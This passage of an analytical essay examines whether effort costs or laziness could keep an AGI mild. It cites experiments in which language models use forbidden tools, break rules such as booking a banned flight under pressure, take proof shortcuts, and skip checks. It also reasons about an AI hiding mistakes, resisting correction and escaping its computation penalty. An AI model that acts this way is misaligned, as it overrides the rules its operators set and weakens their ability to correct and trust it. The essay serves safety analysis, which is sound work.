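An AGI might also rewrite itself. Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* explains why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal would expect to do at least as well as the satisficer, so becoming one is often an easy way for the satisficer to meet its standard.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can decline to get 10. She knows she will accept the 9 because it meets her standard, so her expected total is 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

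Other commenters objected that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss. And an agent that places no value on a tenth paperclip gains nothing from holding out. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a limit on how much it can value. The disagreement is partly about what "satisficer" means.

An AGI with an effort cost maximizes benefits minus effort, so Sally's problem doesn't arise in the same form. If the AGI removed the effort cost, its future self would work harder than its present self wants. But human behavior is a reason not to rely on this argument. People have built-in effort costs, yet some take stimulants to make studying easier, because they want the result and see their reluctance to work as an obstacle. A brain-like AGI might remove its effort cost for the same reason.

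Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits an agent in another way. Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned that a maximizer's goal may leave out things its operators care about, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary plans by expected value and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%. Each plan is then at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole range. If one in a million of the original plans involves building an unlimited helper, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

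That is reassuring for one decision, but over 1,000 decisions the chance could reach about 10%. The protection also depends on dangerous plans being rare in the starting range. According to Arbital's article, a quantilizer may also fail to achieve good long-term outcomes if they were very unlikely in the starting range.

An effort cost can turn a maximizer into something like a quantilizer. Kinniment's ticket player, who pays 0.02 per ticket, stops at the first number of 0.8 or higher. That amounts to picking at random from the best 20% of tickets, so no ticket is more than five times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. This limit holds only if the agent comes up with plans at random. A skilled planner thinks of the best plans first, so it could find an extreme one without a long search.

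### Greater skill makes larger plans worthwhile

A fixed cost per unit of effort doesn't limit how much an AGI can achieve. If a plan is worth 10 and needs 100 units of effort at a cost of 1 per unit, its net value is −90 and the AGI rejects it. If the AGI later becomes skilled enough to carry out the plan with 5 units, the net value rises to 5 and the AGI accepts it, even though its goals and the cost per unit haven't changed. A hard budget of 20 units would likewise rule out the plan at 100 units but allow it at 5.

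The designer could raise the effort cost to 20 per unit, which would make the plan worth −90 again. But an AGI's skills rarely improve equally. Carrying a parcel next door might be worth 5 before effort is counted and still take 1 unit of effort, so the increase would lower its net value from 4 to −15. Raising the cost to match the AGI's best skills would stop it from doing tasks it hasn't become better at.

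Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people who say they have no great ambitions would accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Many of us don't try to change the world partly because it takes so much work, so our restraint gives us little reason to expect restraint from an AGI that finds it easy.

Cheaper computation has a similar effect to greater skill, because it lets an AI do more work within the same budget. *SeVerus* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It gave two AI models, Sol and Luna, a budget of $5 for each attempt to prove that a program was correct. Overall, Luna processed 3.8 times as many input tokens as Sol at about a fifth of the cost, or roughly 18 times as many per dollar. On 44 problems where Sol had run out of money, Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes, spent $0.73 and solved 16, including six that Sol had never solved.

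### Shortcuts and skipped checks

An effort cost applies to careful work as well as to excessive work. Suppose a check takes 2 units of effort and prevents a 1% chance of a loss that the AGI values at 100, so the check is worth 1. If the effort cost is 0.25 per unit, the total is 0.5 and the AGI does the check. If the designer raises the effort cost to 1 per unit to make the AGI less persistent, the total is 2 and the AGI skips the check.

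Experiments suggest that language models will sometimes take forbidden shortcuts, although none of these experiments imposed an effort cost. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, while increasingly urgent messages put the model under pressure, for example by cutting its time or resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model chooses the forbidden tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%, which rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name.

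The model should have given up once the safe tool kept failing, but an effort cost wouldn't have made it do so. Suppose finishing is worth 10 and using either tool has an effort cost of 1. Then trying the safe tool again is worth −1, quitting is worth 0 and using the forbidden tool is worth 9. The effort cost discourages the model from retrying the safe tool, but only a separate penalty for harm can make quitting better than using the forbidden tool.

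Jiang and Tang (2026) found in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that models also break rules more often when the rules get in the way of finishing a task. One agent had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searched for trains, found that none would arrive in time and decided to book a flight as an exception. Across several kinds of task, GPT-4o followed 71% of its rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Asking it to review its plan first didn't help.

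In both experiments, the pressure came partly from messages about the task's urgency. Urgency raises the value of finishing, whereas an effort cost makes the work less attractive. So the results show that models will sacrifice safety to finish a task, but not how much an effort cost would add. *SeVerus* found shortcuts even when money wasn't short. A checker flagged them in 24% of Luna's attempts and 13% of Sol's, and Luna seldom came close to spending its budget.

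In the same study, after the checker flagged a shortcut, the models usually replaced it with a real proof. Sol eventually succeeded in 67 of its 72 flagged attempts, and Luna in 101 of its 138. An outside check can therefore partly remedy cheating when it is easy to detect, as it is in a formal proof, but it is much harder to detect that an agent should have asked someone a question.

### The price of asking permission

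Asking takes effort, and the agent may have to wait for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that is missing a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there to find. In their model, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

chance = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

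Here p is the initial chance that the answer is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Suppose p is 0.8, α is 0.5, each search costs 1 and delay costs nothing. If asking costs 2, the agent should ask at once. It should ask after three failed searches if asking costs 5, and after five if asking costs 15.

If its searches keep failing, this agent always eventually asks, because it can't finish without the answer. A real agent could guess instead, which takes almost no effort.

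More is at stake when the decision is whether to act at all. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI can ask a person, who may then shut it down. Suppose the AI suspects that its action is harmful and sees a 10% chance that the person has a reason to stop the action. Stopping it would prevent a loss of 20, and reviewing it would cost 2. Asking is then worth 10% of 18, or 1.8, so the AI asks only if asking costs less. If the person considers harm too unlikely to be worth a review, the AI never asks, however small the cost of asking.

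*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a formula to calculate what share of an agent's actions people should review. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it, the best share is 92%. When the harm is about a third of the review cost, the best share is 22%. So if an AGI's own effort cost made each review about two and a half times as costly, it might conclude that most of its actions no longer needed review. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, but they show how sensitive the best level of oversight can be to the cost of review.

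#### When correction takes effort

Laziness should make an AGI easier to switch off, because resisting shutdown takes more effort than being off, which takes none. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that an AI with a penalty on computation might turn itself off once the benefit of computing further no longer outweighs the penalty.

Effort costs could discourage an AGI from accepting correction when it leads to more work. Admitting a mistake may mean spending 30 hours redoing the job, while hiding it might take a minute, so effort costs alone would favor hiding it. In Rubicon, giving up on a goal should bring disappointment that reflects the effort already spent, so an AGI built that way might find it harder to accept correction late in a project than early on. A higher effort cost would increase that disappointment.

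A designer could exempt checking, asking and accepting correction from the effort cost. But the AGI would then have a reason to classify other work as checking, and the exemption would also cover excessive checking, such as an AI repeatedly recounting its paperclips. It would probably be safer to exempt only a limited number of checks, and to always exempt stopping when told to.

### Failures that the biology suggests

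Experience can change how much an agent minds effort even if its primary cost signal stays fixed. Industriousness training slightly increases people's willingness to choose hard tasks, apparently because they come to associate effort with reward. Suppose an AGI's effort cost starts at 1 per unit, and years of successful hard work give each unit a learned value of 0.9. The net cost of a plan that needs 100 units then falls from 100 to 10. If the learned value rose above 1, the AGI would seek out work for its own sake. Nobody knows whether the effect would be larger in an AGI that had completed millions of rewarded tasks than it is in people. A designer could reduce the risk by not rewarding difficulty during training and by capping the learned value.

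Opportunity costs could stop limiting an AGI once it commits to a goal. Rubicon's give-up rule has no term for alternatives, so making the AGI's time more valuable would affect which goals it accepted but not how long it pursued them. The AGI might also overlook the option of stopping to ask, much as players in the fishing game seemed to overlook better catches. Regular interruptions that return the AGI to goal selection would help, but would leave some work unfinished.

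An AGI's reward system could cancel an effort cost by scaling up benefits. Rubicon's utility term depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so a designer who doubled the cost would achieve nothing if the reward system automatically doubled the benefits too. A brain with effort costs can still become compulsive when the balance shifts too far toward benefits, as happens in some Parkinson's patients who can't stop gambling while on dopamine agonists.

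Something similar can already happen in language model training. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) explains that training often compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, so only the differences between the rewards matter. A common version also divides those differences by the spread of the rewards. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length penalties. Doubling the penalty then doubles both the differences and the spread, so the training signal stays the same.

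An effort penalty strong enough to prevent harm may also prevent useful work. Suppose a harmful plan is worth 10 to an AGI and takes 1 unit of effort, because the AGI only has to persuade someone to do something terrible. A useful job is worth 12 and takes 6 units. The AGI drops the useful job once the penalty reaches 2 per unit but keeps the harmful plan until it reaches 10, so no penalty can deter the harm without also stopping the job. Raising the penalty works only when the harmful plan offers less value per unit of effort than the useful job.

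There is direct evidence that tight limits stop current systems from doing useful work. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* warns that too high a length penalty can push the reward for a long, correct answer toward zero, leaving it little higher than the reward for a wrong one. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had three coding agents write software tests under different time limits. With 60 seconds, the average pass rate was 10.5% for tests in Java and 5.5% for tests in Python. With 600 seconds, both rates were above 90%. The agents could write working tests, but a minute was often too short to write, check and repair them.

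A designer who looks only at how much effort the AGI saves could miss this problem. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a coding agent that fails early can appear economical. It recommends also reporting the cost per successful task.

### Gaming the penalty

An AGI could also look for gaps in the penalty. In Kinniment's example, an AI is penalized for its computation but can take an "escape" action that moves some of it somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. Escaping is an excellent plan by the AI's own standards, and an AI that searched long enough would find it.

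Kinniment notes hopefully that the penalty discourages long searches. Until the AI escapes the penalty, it is penalized for thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If most of those plans are harmless, it will usually take one before it finds a way to escape. Even a badly specified penalty could therefore make the AI somewhat less likely to escape it.

Kinniment doesn't put numbers on this, but we can with the ticket game. Assume that one plan in 1,000 is an escape and that escapes are the best plans available. At a price of 0.02, the AI picks at random from the best 20% of plans, so it has a 0.5% chance of escaping each time it decides. The chance of at least one escape is 39% over 100 decisions and 92% over 500. Kinniment notes that any constant chance of escape will eventually lead to one, unless the AI makes only a limited number of decisions or something else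 keeps it mild.

Partial escapes make this worse. If the AI moves three quarters of its thinking beyond the reach of the penalty, each new plan costs it a quarter as much. It then becomes choosier, which makes another escape more likely:

| Price per plan | Plans the AI will accept | Chance of escaping per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Best 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | Best 10% | 1% |
| 0.00125 | Best 5% | 2% |
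| 0.00005 | Best 1% | 10% |
| 0.0000005 | Best 0.1% | 100% |

Each time the AI escapes some of the penalty, it becomes less mild, and its mildness was what kept it from escaping more. Kinniment worries that this feedback could produce a sharp change from mild behavior to full maximizing. A small reduction in the penalty might set it off, or the AI might start to expect larger rewards from its plans. Months of mild behavior would then be poor evidence that the AI would stay mild.

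Kinniment presents all this as exploratory and doesn't expect a simple version to produce stable mildness. Like the quantilizer comparison, the protection depends on the AI coming across plans more or less at random, but an AI that understood its own penalty might think of the escape first.

### Would laziness be shallow or unprofitable?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could give an AI lasting laziness. They predict that penalizing it for working too hard on practice problems would produce only "a surface patch" that wouldn't survive as the AI grew more capable and began to modify itself. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler way to organize planning than "push a little, don't push too hard and don't build anything else that will."

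No experiment has tested this prediction about superintelligence. Current effort settings show that developers can make a model do less, but not whether the tendency is deep-seated. Animals are a partial counterexample, since evolution gave them effort costs that affect nearly everything they do, probably because energy was scarce. A brain-like AGI might get its effort cost from a similar built-in signal, without having to learn laziness from practice problems. That is a better answer to the claim that laziness must be shallow than to the delegation argument, because people have deep-seated effort costs and still invent machines to do their work.

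Yudkowsky and Soares also say that companies won't build lazy AI because it would be less profitable. But companies have a strong reason to save computation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that spending on tokens can reach millions of dollars a year, and that Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for AI coding in four months. In one successful coding task, three kinds of wasteful behavior accounted for 17% of the cost.

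Businesses want to pay less for each finished job, but they don't want the agent to abandon the task. This rewards an agent for finding easier ways to succeed and penalizes it for giving up. The incentive could reduce endless checking and pointless searches, but it also encourages developers to build agents skilled enough to turn a plan needing 100 units of effort into one needing 5.
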